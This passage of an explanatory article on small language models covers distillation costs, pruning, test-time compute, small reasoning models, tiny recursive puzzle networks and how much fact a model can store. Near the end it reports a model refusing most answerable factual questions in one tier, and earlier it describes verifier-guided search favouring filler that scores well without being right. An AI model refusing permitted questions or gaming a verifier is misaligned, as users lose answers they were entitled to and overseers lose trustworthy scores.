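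Lₛ is the student's loss on ordinary text, Lₜ is the teacher's, N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The last factor measures how well the student can copy the teacher. It shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, much as in the Chinchilla formula. The multiplier m grows as the teacher gets better relative to what the student could have achieved alone.

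A better teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second. Beyond some point the second rises more than the first falls, and the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time can be as useful as a larger one trained briefly.

*Ministral 3* (2026) reports that the French company Mistral also found a capacity gap when pretraining its small models, but that the students kept benefiting from stronger teachers in post-training. Mistral used a 24-billion-parameter teacher for pretraining and its stronger Mistral Medium 3 for part of post-training. Both teams' findings suggest that a student needs a teacher suited to its size when learning to predict text in general, but can make use of a much stronger one when learning how to answer.

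The cost of a distilled model has three parts. Using the rules of six operations per parameter for training and two for running a model, it is about

6 × Nₛ × Dₛ + 2 × Nₜ × Dₛ + 6 × Nₜ × Dₜ

for training the student, running the teacher on the student's text and training the teacher. Take a student with 8 billion parameters that trains on 1 trillion tokens, and a teacher with 70 billion that trained on 15 trillion. Training the student takes 4.8 × 10²² operations, running the teacher takes 1.4 × 10²³ and training the teacher took 6.3 × 10²⁴. Even with the teacher already built, running it costs about three times as much as training the student.

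The compute goes to training the teacher, running the teacher and training the student, and the best split depends on the total compute and the student's size. According to Busbridge and colleagues' formula, for a student of up to about 3 billion parameters and a total of 10²¹ operations, most of the compute should go to training the teacher. At 10²⁵ operations, nearly all of it should be split evenly between training the student and running the teacher. For students above 10 billion parameters, a small total should go mostly to training the student, and a large one should be divided equally among the three. If all of this compute is used to produce a single student, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student.

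Given enough tokens or compute, it is better to train the student alone, but larger students need more before ordinary training catches up with distillation. Below that point, distillation is better if the teacher already exists or will have other uses. If a developer must train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training gives a better student for the same total compute.

That last result assumes an unlimited supply of text. In the example above, spending all 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations on the student would mean training it on about 135 trillion tokens, about 35 times as many as in DataComp-LM's filtered collection. Hardly anyone could follow the advice at that scale without repeating text many times. The formula also predicts only loss, and only on English web text.

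### Cutting a large model down

A student can also be made from the teacher by pruning. A developer removes the less important parts of a trained model and continues training what is left, usually with the original model as the teacher. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes how Nvidia made two models of about 4 billion parameters from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. One has 16 of the original 32 layers. The other has all 32, but they are narrower, with each token represented by 3,072 numbers instead of 4,096.

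Training a small model from a larger one costs little when the larger one is free to download. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which applies Nvidia's method to a Polish model, reports that the method needs less than 3% of the original pretraining data and produces models that do up to 16% better on the MMLU benchmark than models of the same size trained from scratch.

Much of the advantage of pruning, or cutting down a larger model, comes from the training that model has already had. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the 8-billion-parameter Llama design on 200 billion tokens, cut it in half by several methods and trained each result on another 50 billion. One narrowed model averaged 66.3% on eight tests. A model of the same shape trained from scratch averaged 59.9% after 50 billion tokens, but 67.5% after 250 billion, the total used by the pruned model and its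 parent. When the team removed about 81% of the parameters, pruning gave almost no advantage. Removing individual parameters instead of whole layers or columns preserved more ability, but models pruned this way hardly run faster on ordinary chips.

Xiao and colleagues, who proposed the densing law, raised a more general objection. They compared several compressed models with their originals on capability density, the ratio of effective to actual size. The compressed models included Meta's Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters and one of Nvidia's pruned Llamas. All had a lower density than the model they came from, except Google's Gemma 2 9B, which was distilled from a 27-billion-parameter model. Density should have risen if pruning removed only the least useful parameters. The researchers suspected that developers had not trained the small models for long enough afterwards.

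Mistral's results are the best test of that suspicion. It pruned its 24-billion-parameter model to 14 billion, retrained it with the original as teacher, pruned that result to 8 billion, and repeated the process to reach 3 billion. The new models trained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, compared with about 94 billion for Nvidia's half-depth Llama.

| Base model | Parameters | MMLU | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
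| Mistral Small 3.1, the original | 24 billion | 81% | 79% | 56% |
| Ministral 3 | 14 billion | 79% | 75% | 68% |
| Ministral 3 | 8 billion | 76% | 68% | 63% |
| Ministral 3 | 3 billion | 71% | 59% | 60% |

Alibaba's Qwen3 models lose 3.5 to 5.3 points on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of MMLU, each time their parameters halve. The three Ministral models lost about 0.9, 2.1 and 3.1 points per halving from their 24-billion-parameter original, so by this measure all three are denser than the original. Comparing them with only one family of models is crude, but the gap is fairly large and is consistent with the idea that the earlier compressed models needed more training.

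Low-cost ways of shrinking a model can still damage its abilities. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) tested an Nvidia version of Llama with half its layers removed. After some further training, it kept only 49% of the original's score on grade-school maths problems and 34% on short programming tasks. The researchers call this result suggestive because the model differs from their own in several ways. In *ShortOPD*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note that developers mostly check pruned models on multiple-choice tests, which can hide a collapse in the ability to write full answers. Their pruned models scored 1.6 to 4.4 times as high after on-policy distillation from the unpruned model as after standard retraining.

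So newer work shows that the observation does not always hold. A compressed model can be denser than its original if the developer trains it on trillions of tokens, though that much training makes compression more than a small final step.

### Do distilled models make large ones unnecessary?

A 32-billion-parameter student came within 7 points of its 671-billion-parameter teacher on AIME, but it still depended on the larger model, which somebody had to train first, as with synthetic text. In the example with the 8-billion-parameter student, training the teacher took about 130 times as many operations as training the student. A cost estimate that covers only the student leaves out that computation.

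Students also usually trail their teachers, as DeepSeek's and the Qwen3 students did, but there are exceptions. Agarwal and colleagues trained a student that beat a teacher of the same size on grade-school maths problems, on which the teacher scored only 20.5%. Some of Busbridge and colleagues' students had a lower loss than their teachers. All three Ministral models beat their original on the MATH problems, perhaps because of their training data, and Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on MATH and GPQA. In these cases the student had other sources of improvement or the teacher was weak, and no small student beat a frontier teacher across all tasks.

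The better defence of distillation is that many students can share one teacher. If the 70-billion-parameter teacher in the example trains a single student, the total is 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations. If it trains a hundred, the total per student falls to about 2.5 × 10²³, a saving of 96%. DeepSeek trained six students on one set of samples, and Mistral made nine models from one original. Most teachers are also products that earn money.

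This is a good argument that a small model can be cheap even when you count the teacher's cost. It doesn't show that large models are unnecessary, because developers can keep making cheap students only if somebody keeps training new teachers. The specialist models that large developers now use as teachers are no larger than their students, but each one needs its own costly training in its field. Distillation mainly gives small models abilities that a stronger model already has. Advances in the most capable models still come from larger training runs and reinforcement learning.

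### Limits on learning from closed models

Many developers distil from models they do not own. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The review found that Chinese models are being trained on American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their technical safeguards against distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that these measures, together with new US rules on access to overseas data centres, delayed models such as GLM-5.5 from the Chinese company Z.AI. The US rules limit the computing power that developers need to train student models and run teacher models. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation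 Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many Chinese developers turned to Google's models after OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their safeguards.

Restrictions on distilling from closed models probably delay small models by months. Anyone can still distil from open-weight models, and the best of these are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Open-weight models also provide the full next-token probabilities that on-policy distillation needs, which closed services generally do not.

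The delay could grow if large open models are released less often. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. With one release a year instead of two, the newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, so small models that learn from it would start about three months further behind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can still distil from their own best models, so the restrictions should slow independent small models more than the ones those companies sell.

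## Can a small model make up the difference by thinking longer?

Distillation improves a small model before anyone uses it. Using more computation on each question, which researchers call test-time compute, can also improve its answers without changing its parameters. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. It can also answer the same question many times, so that a program can pick the most common answer. Or a second model, called a verifier, can score the attempts, or the separate steps inside them, so that a program can keep the best.

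### Why more attempts help, and when they don't

Suppose a model solves a given problem with probability p on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 10% and ten attempts, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

| Chance per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
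| 30% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

These are only the chances that at least one attempt is right, and something still has to pick out the right one. That can be easy for a computer program, because a tester can run it. For a maths contest with whole-number answers, a program can pick the most common answer, which works as long as the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, more attempts only make this method more likely to pick the wrong answer. For an essay or a piece of business advice, there is usually no test to run and no two attempts match.

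When right answers are rare, most of the answers that pass an unreliable checker can still be wrong. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and makes 100 attempts, of which about one will be right. A checker that passes every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones will pass about five wrong answers, so a random pick from those that passed will be right about one time in six.

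In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an open coding model repeated attempts at SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in open-source software. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. If every bug had been equally hard, with a 16% chance of a fix per attempt, the model would have fixed practically all of them well before the 250th attempt. It must therefore have had almost no chance of fixing many of them on any given attempt. The 56% counts a bug as fixed if any attempt passed the benchmark's own tests, which a programmer facing a new bug wouldn't have.

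### The 2024 comparison with a larger model

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked whether a developer with a fixed amount of compute should train a bigger model or let a smaller one work longer. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. They chose mathematics because they expected extra computation to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the hard part is drawing inferences from it. They sampled 2,048 answers to each question and sorted the questions into five difficulty levels by how often the model was right.

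One method was search, guided by a verifier that the team trained to predict, after each step of a solution, how likely that solution was to end correctly. In beam search, the model writes several possible first steps, a program keeps those with the highest scores, the model continues each of them in several ways, and the process repeats. This beat the simpler method of scoring only finished answers when the model made few attempts, but the advantage mostly disappeared as the number of attempts grew. On easy questions, accuracy fell as the search grew, because the search began to find text that scored well without being right, such as repetitive filler or solutions only one or two steps long.

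In the other method, revision, the team trained the model to correct its earlier answers. Revision also turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones, so the team used a vote or a verifier to choose among the versions. One long series of revisions worked best on easy questions, and a mixture of revisions and fresh starts worked best on hard ones. With the best mixture for each level of difficulty, 64 samples could beat 256 independent attempts. That comparison leaves out the 2,048 samples it took to find out how hard each question was.

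For the main comparison, the larger model had about 14 times as many parameters and the same amount of training text, so both training and using it took about 14 times the compute. The smaller model could spend the difference on writing more. By the usual rules of six operations per parameter in training and two in use, a model can write this many times as many tokens as one with M times its parameters, for the same total compute:

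M + 3 × (M − 1) / R

R is the number of tokens the larger model writes in use, divided by the number it trained on. For M = 14, the smaller model can write 258 times as many tokens as the larger one if R is 0.16, 63 times as many if R is 0.79, and 16 times as many if R is 22.

The smaller model generally did better on easy questions, and on medium-difficulty questions when R was low. The larger model tended to do better on hard questions and when R was high. No search method made much progress on the hardest fifth of questions, as the table above would suggest. If a model solves a question once in a thousand tries, a hundred attempts give it only about a 10% chance of solving it.

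R is high for any popular commercial model, so the case for small models in ordinary business use is weaker than the headline result suggests. In that result, a small model beat one 14 times larger, but the larger model gave only one answer to each question, without search or revision.

### What later work found

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) later reported that small models could overcome a much larger gap in size. With verifier-guided search, a model with 1 billion parameters can beat one with 405 billion on 500 MATH problems, according to the paper, and a 7-billion-parameter model did better than OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 on MATH and on the AIME 2024 contest. The best search method depended heavily on the small model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem, so a user can't simply copy the settings to another task.

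Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested this more broadly in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*. They generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models of 7 billion to 235 billion parameters, on four sets of reasoning problems. No single strategy was best in every case, but for a given type of model, the best achievable result kept improving as the compute budget grew.

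Meanwhile, OpenAI's o1 had popularised a different approach, in which developers use reinforcement learning to train a model to write long chains of reasoning by itself. Users then need no separate verifier, but developers still need a way to recognise right answers during training, because reinforcement learning on reasoning works best when a program can check each attempt.

### Small models trained to reason at length

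Researchers at the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo have reported some of the highest scores for models of this size. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes their model, VibeThinker-1.5B, which they built from a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model by Alibaba.

They first trained it on worked solutions, saving copies of the model during training. For each branch of mathematics, they kept the copy most likely to get a problem right at least once in k attempts, the quantity in the formula above, even if another copy was better on a single attempt. They then averaged the parameters of the chosen copies. They reasoned that reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that the model sometimes finds.

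During reinforcement learning, the model tried each problem several times, and the problem's influence on training depended on p, the share of attempts that were right:

weight = exp(−λ × [p × ln(2p) + (1 − p) × ln(2(1 − p))])

The part in square brackets is zero when p is one half, so those problems get full weight. It rises to 0.69 when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and the constant λ sets how much this lowers the weight. Training therefore concentrates on problems the model solves about half the time.

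VibeThinker-1.5B scored 74% on AIME 2025, compared with 4% for the Alibaba model it was built on and 70% for DeepSeek's original R1, which has more than 400 times as many parameters. Post-training took about 3,900 chip-hours, or $7,800 at $2 an hour, not including what Alibaba spent on pretraining.

In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed with a model twice the size, built from a 3-billion-parameter coding model by Alibaba. Stronger teacher models wrote several solutions to each problem, and the team discarded those that failed an answer check or a program test. A second round of training used only solutions of at least 5,000 tokens to problems that the older VibeThinker got wrong at least three times out of four. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the model in mathematics, then programming, then science, allowing up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. They distilled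 the best work from those three stages into one model, then trained it to follow instructions.

The table compares both models with others on a maths contest, a programming test and the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.7 billion | 37% | 27% | 40% |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 74% | 51% | 47% |
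| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 91% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4 billion | 80% | 62% | 76% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 14 billion | 68% | 57% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 93% | 81% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 96% | 87% | 92% |

Weibo took the other models' scores from published reports and leaderboards. LiveCodeBench v6 has a short and a long version, so the scores in the programming column are the least comparable.

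VibeThinker-3B nearly matches DeepSeek V3.2 in mathematics and programming but trails it by 12 points in science. Similarly, Limite's high scores are all in contest mathematics. Contest answers and programs are easy to check, so developers can train on them by reinforcement learning at little cost. GPQA, a science test, requires more knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology. Weibo's researchers suggest that reasoning can fit into few parameters while broad knowledge needs many.

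Test questions may have leaked into the training data. VibeThinker-1.5B's developers point out that Alibaba released their starting model in September 2024, before AIME 2025 took place. They did their own training in 2025, so the release date doesn't rule out leakage at that stage, but they removed examples that shared a run of ten words or word pieces with a test question. VibeThinker-3B provides stronger evidence because it was tested on new problems, though contest problems of this kind follow familiar patterns. In programming contests that the website LeetCode held between 25 April and 31 May 2026, 123 of VibeThinker-3B's 128 first submissions passed all the hidden tests, compared with 122 for GPT-5.2 and all 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

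The team also combined long reasoning with voting. The model makes 32 attempts at a problem and lists five key claims from each. It then tries to refute each claim, and an attempt's vote counts for

(share of its five claims that survive)⁵

An attempt counts as 1 vote if all five of its claims hold up, 0.33 if four do and 0.08 if three do. The answer with the largest total wins, so one attempt with five sound claims can outvote three that each contain one doubtful claim. This voting raised the score on AIME 2026 from 94.3% to 97.1%, removing about half the errors, but raised the score on GPQA only from 70.2% to 72.9%. Voting can only pick an answer that the model finds in at least one of its 32 attempts, and a fact it never learned won't appear in any of them.

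### Tiny models that solve puzzles

Much smaller networks have done well on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, usually with two tries. In a New York University study cited in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the average online worker solved 77% of the public test puzzles in the first version, ARC-AGI-1. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, is much harder for AI systems.

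Sapient, a research lab in Singapore, described a 27-million-parameter network (HRM) for such puzzles in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025). Months later, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced it with the simpler Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 7 million parameters in two layers. *Less is More* won first prize for papers in that year's ARC contest, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

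TRM reuses its two layers hundreds of times. It keeps three things in memory, all as lists of numbers: the question x, its current answer y, and a scratchpad z. It works as follows:

1. The network updates the scratchpad z from x, y and z, six times in a row.
2. The same network then updates the answer y from y and z.
3. It repeats these seven passes three times, which makes 21 passes and completes one improvement step.
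4. It takes up to 16 improvement steps, each starting from the last y and z.

That comes to 336 passes through a two-layer network, or 672 layers of computation, all without writing any text. The training procedure compares the answer with the correct one after every improvement step, so the network learns to improve a draft.

| Model | Parameters | Hard Sudoku | Hard mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
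|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55% | 75% | 40% | 5% |
| TRM | 7 million | 75% | 85% | 45% | 8% |
| TRM without attention | 5 to 19 million | 87% | 0% | 30% | 2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 0% | 0% | 16% | 1% |

The Sudoku model trained on 1,000 puzzles, each shuffled in 1,000 ways that keep the rules intact, and was tested on 423,000 new ones. Enlarging the network to four layers, with about the same total computation, lowered its score from 87% to 80%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks memorise such a small training set, but offers no theory for why recursion helps so much.

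Each of these models is trained for one kind of puzzle and, unlike a general language model, can't answer a question in English or write a program. The design that did best on Sudoku solved no mazes. TRM also gives one fixed answer to each input. According to *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), a later design called GRAM turns this kind of recursion into a generative model, which can produce several answers.

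### What produced the gain on ARC

ARC Prize, which runs the contest, tested HRM on hidden puzzles. Its report, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, gives scores of 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with the 41% Sapient had reported on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. ARC Prize later measured TRM at 40% on ARC-AGI-1 and 6.2% on ARC-AGI-2.

Sapient credited its model's score to a brain-inspired design in which a slow network plans and a fast one handles details. ARC Prize replaced this design with an ordinary network of the same size, and the score fell by only about five points. The outer loop, which feeds the draft answer back in for another round, mattered far more. Going from one round to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from training with the loop. A network trained with 16 rounds but given only one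 round in the test scored over 15 points more than a network trained with one round.

The training data mattered too. When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives the new grid and an identity number but not the puzzle's example grids, so it must have learned in training which rule belongs to that number. Its developers therefore train it on the example grids from the test puzzles, though not on the test answers. When ARC Prize trained it on only those examples, leaving out 560 other puzzles, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% when they were included. Most of HRM's skill thus comes from training on the test's own examples, and it can't attempt a new puzzle without more training.

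The extreme case is CompressARC, which has just 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in one set and 34% in another.

Tiny networks can be expensive mainly because they are trained during the test. HRM cost $1.48 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and TRM cost $1.76. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes a way to reduce training during the test by training TRM on 1,280 public puzzles in advance and then briefly adjusting it to the contest puzzles. The advance training took 48 hours on four H100 chips, and the adjusted model scored 6.67% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

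Answering also takes more computation than the parameter count suggests, as *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out about recursive models in general. For each cell of the grid, TRM's 336 passes through 7 million parameters take about as much arithmetic as one pass through a model with 2.4 billion. TRM does this for 1,000 rotated, recoloured or shifted versions of each puzzle and takes a vote. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that the vote adds about 11 points on the first attempt.

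### Solving new puzzles without retraining

A network from the AI company Pathway avoids training on the test's examples. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, describe a 150-million-parameter model that reads a puzzle's example grids one after another and updates a memory, S, as it goes. It then works on the new grid in a separate workspace, H, by repeating

next H = F(H, S)

a fixed number of times, and converts only the final H into an answer. F is the same network on every round, and its parameters don't change. Pathway trained the model on public and private collections of ARC-style puzzles and has kept the exact dimensions and update rules secret.

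BDH-CQ solved 29.5% of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles. Pathway estimates that each puzzle cost $0.0007, based on 0.85 seconds of computing on a chip that rents for $3 an hour. The closest commercial rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort, scored 34.2% at $0.008 per puzzle, about 11 times the cost, according to TechRadar's *Tiny 150M AI model runs 11X cheaper than ChatGPT* (2026). The 11-fold saving is uncertain because the Pathway paper also gives a cost of $0.0027 for a run with the same 29.5% score, which would be about a third of Luna's cost. The strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, score 97 to 98% at $0.50 to $0.60 per puzzle.

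More rounds of computation helped here too, raising the score from 21% at the lowest of three effort levels to 29.5% at the highest. The lowest level cost only 22% less than the highest. On simpler puzzles, the model could sort up to five bars by height almost perfectly, but got only one of 24 outputs right with eight bars. In another set of 160 puzzles with three test grids each, it solved only one or two of the three in 52 puzzles, which suggests it often has only a partial or unstable version of the rule.

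Developers have since applied the recursive idea to language models. Engdahl and colleagues mention HRM-Text, a one-billion-parameter language model built on HRM's design that achieved strong results in reading and mathematics. In November 2026 Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight language model that also runs text through the same layers repeatedly, according to Artificial Analysis. If this approach works at scale, a small model could do more computation for each token instead of generating more tokens.

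### What the extra tokens cost

Most small language models currently reason by writing out long stretches of text. K2 Horizon 7B uses 99,000 output tokens per task on Artificial Analysis' index. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B uses 84,000, which takes about 4.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per task, not counting the text it reads. A model with ten times as many active parameters would need no more operations if it finished in 8,400 tokens. At the makers' figure of 52 tokens a second on an iPhone, MiniCPM5 would take 27 minutes to write 84,000 tokens.

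The same arithmetic applies to the bill. Suppose a large model costs $10 per million output tokens and writes 10,000 tokens for a task, which comes to $0.10. A small model costs $1 per million, a tenth as much, but writes eight times as many tokens, so its 80,000 tokens cost $0.08. The price per token is 90% lower and the bill is only 20% lower:

relative cost = price ratio × token ratio = 0.1 × 8 = 0.8

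If the small model wrote more than ten times as many tokens, it would be the more expensive of the two.

Retrying failed tasks can use up the rest of the saving. If the large model succeeds on 90% of tasks and the small one on 70%, and the user pays for another attempt after each failure, a finished task costs about 11 cents with either model. Voting over 32 attempts per question would make the small model in this example cost about 26 times as much as one answer from the large model.

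Developers can train models to write less. In one stage of VibeThinker-3B's reinforcement learning, shorter correct answers earn more than longer correct answers to the same problem. If three correct attempts take 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 tokens, their rewards change from 1 each to 1.20, 0.96 and 0.84. The average stays the same, and wrong answers get nothing extra for being short, so the training doesn't reward the model for giving up early.

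## How much factual knowledge can a small model hold?

Longer reasoning does little to supply a fact that a model never stored. A model can work out 17 × 24 from the rules of multiplication, but no rule gives the year a particular college opened. To answer without outside help, the model must have the year stored in its parameters.

One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities, so identifying one of n takes log₂ n bits. If a college could have opened in any of 500 years, its opening year takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. Knowing which periods are likelier reduces that slightly, but never to zero. Skills take up space differently, because one method of multiplication works for any pair of numbers.

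### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of fact fit into one parameter, using invented facts. They gave each of up to 10 million imaginary people a random birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and gender, which comes to 47.6 bits per person. They trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on short biographies of these people. They used each model's loss on the names and facts alone to calculate how many bits it had learned, then divided by its parameter count.

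The best models held just over 2 bits per parameter, and none held more than 2.3, whatever their depth or width. The names and facts for 10 million people come to about 516 million bits, which would fill 258 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter. After some further training on questions and answers, the models could also use the stored facts, for example to give a person's birthday when asked.

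The model stored 2 bits per parameter only under ideal conditions, with each fact appearing 1,000 times during training. With 100 appearances, it stored about 1 bit. Storing the finished model at eight bits per parameter did not reduce this capacity, but the team's method of storing it at four bits left only 0.7 bits of fact per parameter. Junk text reduced capacity the most. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the model stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without junk. Starting every useful text with the same marker, much as a web address identifies a site, reduced that loss from twentyfold to twofold.

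Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens picked at random from a list of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704, and a model can predict these random strings only by memorising them. To measure how much a model had memorised, the team calculated how many bits it would take to write the strings down with the help of the model's predictions, and subtracted that from the total. The amount memorised grew as the team added strings and then levelled off, at 25 million bits for a model with 6.86 million parameters, equivalent to about 36,000 strings.

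The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is a lower bound, because training may not find the most compact way to store the strings. But a model that can recite a text can't necessarily answer questions about it. In earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, models that had memorised a single fixed biography of each person could answer almost no questions about those people, so 2 bits per parameter is the better guide to how many usable facts a model can hold.

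| Parameters | Facts at 1 bit each | At 2 bits | At 3.6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.4 GB | 0.75 GB | 1.35 GB |
| 15 billion | 1.9 GB | 3.75 GB | 6.75 GB |
| 40 billion | 5 GB | 10 GB | 18 GB |
| 1.6 trillion | 200 GB | 400 GB | 720 GB |

A real model holds less than this, since its parameters also have to store grammar and skills. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or 1.75 gigabytes, so a 7-billion-parameter model could in principle hold them. A 15-billion-parameter model, which could hold up to 3.75 gigabytes, therefore has room for an encyclopedia. It has much less room for the enormous number of facts that few people write about, and its training text rarely repeats those facts often enough for the model to learn them. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization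 Across Neural Language Models* that models reproduce more of their training text when they are larger and when the text contains more duplicates.

### A test of obscure facts

Published models learn from much messier text than invented biographies, yet their knowledge of rare facts still follows their size closely. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote a test of 1,400 factual questions and gave it to 201 models. (This is Bojie Li, chief scientist of the AI assistant company Pine AI, not the Li of the biography experiments.)

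The questions fall into seven tiers of 200, from common knowledge to the very obscure. The easiest tier includes a question about the capital of Portugal, and the fourth includes one about the year National Pingtung University of Education opened. Most of the hard questions come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, or ask about the work of a particular computer scientist. The tiers are based on how six models of increasing size performed, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth model answers it correctly and the third does not. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the six could answer.

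Li scored each model by its share of right answers in each tier, averaged over the seven tiers, after dropping 89 questions with ambiguous or wrong answers. He then fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

score ≈ 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + 0.24

The constant 0.24 follows from his published size estimates. Model size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). Each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points, so the formula predicts a score of about 43% for a 15-billion-parameter model and about 75% for a 1.6-trillion-parameter model. Letting a model reason before answering added only 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs, and nothing on the hardest tier.

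For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active ones, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This makes sense if facts are spread across all the experts. Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar pattern in their experiments with biographies. Their model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, but its storage capacity was only 1.3 times smaller than that of a dense model of the same total size. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B should therefore hold about as many facts as a dense 15-billion-parameter model.

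### Skills have become denser and facts have not

Li also asked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. He fitted

score = b₀ + b₁ × log₁₀(parameters) + b₂ × months

to 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If the densing law held for facts, so that the size needed for a given score halved every 3.5 months, b₂ would be b₁ × log₁₀ 2 / 3.5, or about +0.0129 a month. The measured value was +0.0013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033. That is a gain of about 1.6 points a year where the law predicts more than 15.

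The same kind of fit does detect progress on other tests, as the next table shows. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

| Test | Models | Gain per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 points |
| Li's questions | 100 | 0.13 points |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.03 points |

Models of a given size have improved faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. Developers have learned to fit more reasoning skill into the same number of parameters, but not more facts. This would explain why VibeThinker-3B kept up with DeepSeek V3.2 in mathematics but not in science.

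The first version of Li's paper had serious faults. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran the analysis and found that the code kept each tier's score from falling below zero, although the paper said there was no such floor. Because wrong answers lost a point, the floor mostly helped small models, which guess more. Sturgeon and Chan also judged 131 questions ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion, a figure they did not trust either. Li replied that he had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days, without any review, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

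His revised version drops the penalty and reports ranges. For GPT-5.5, the central estimate is 4.7 trillion and the range is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Refusals also distort the scores, because a refusal gets zero even when the model could have answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, compared with 73% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the fifth tier, Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%, so refusals may explain most of the difference.

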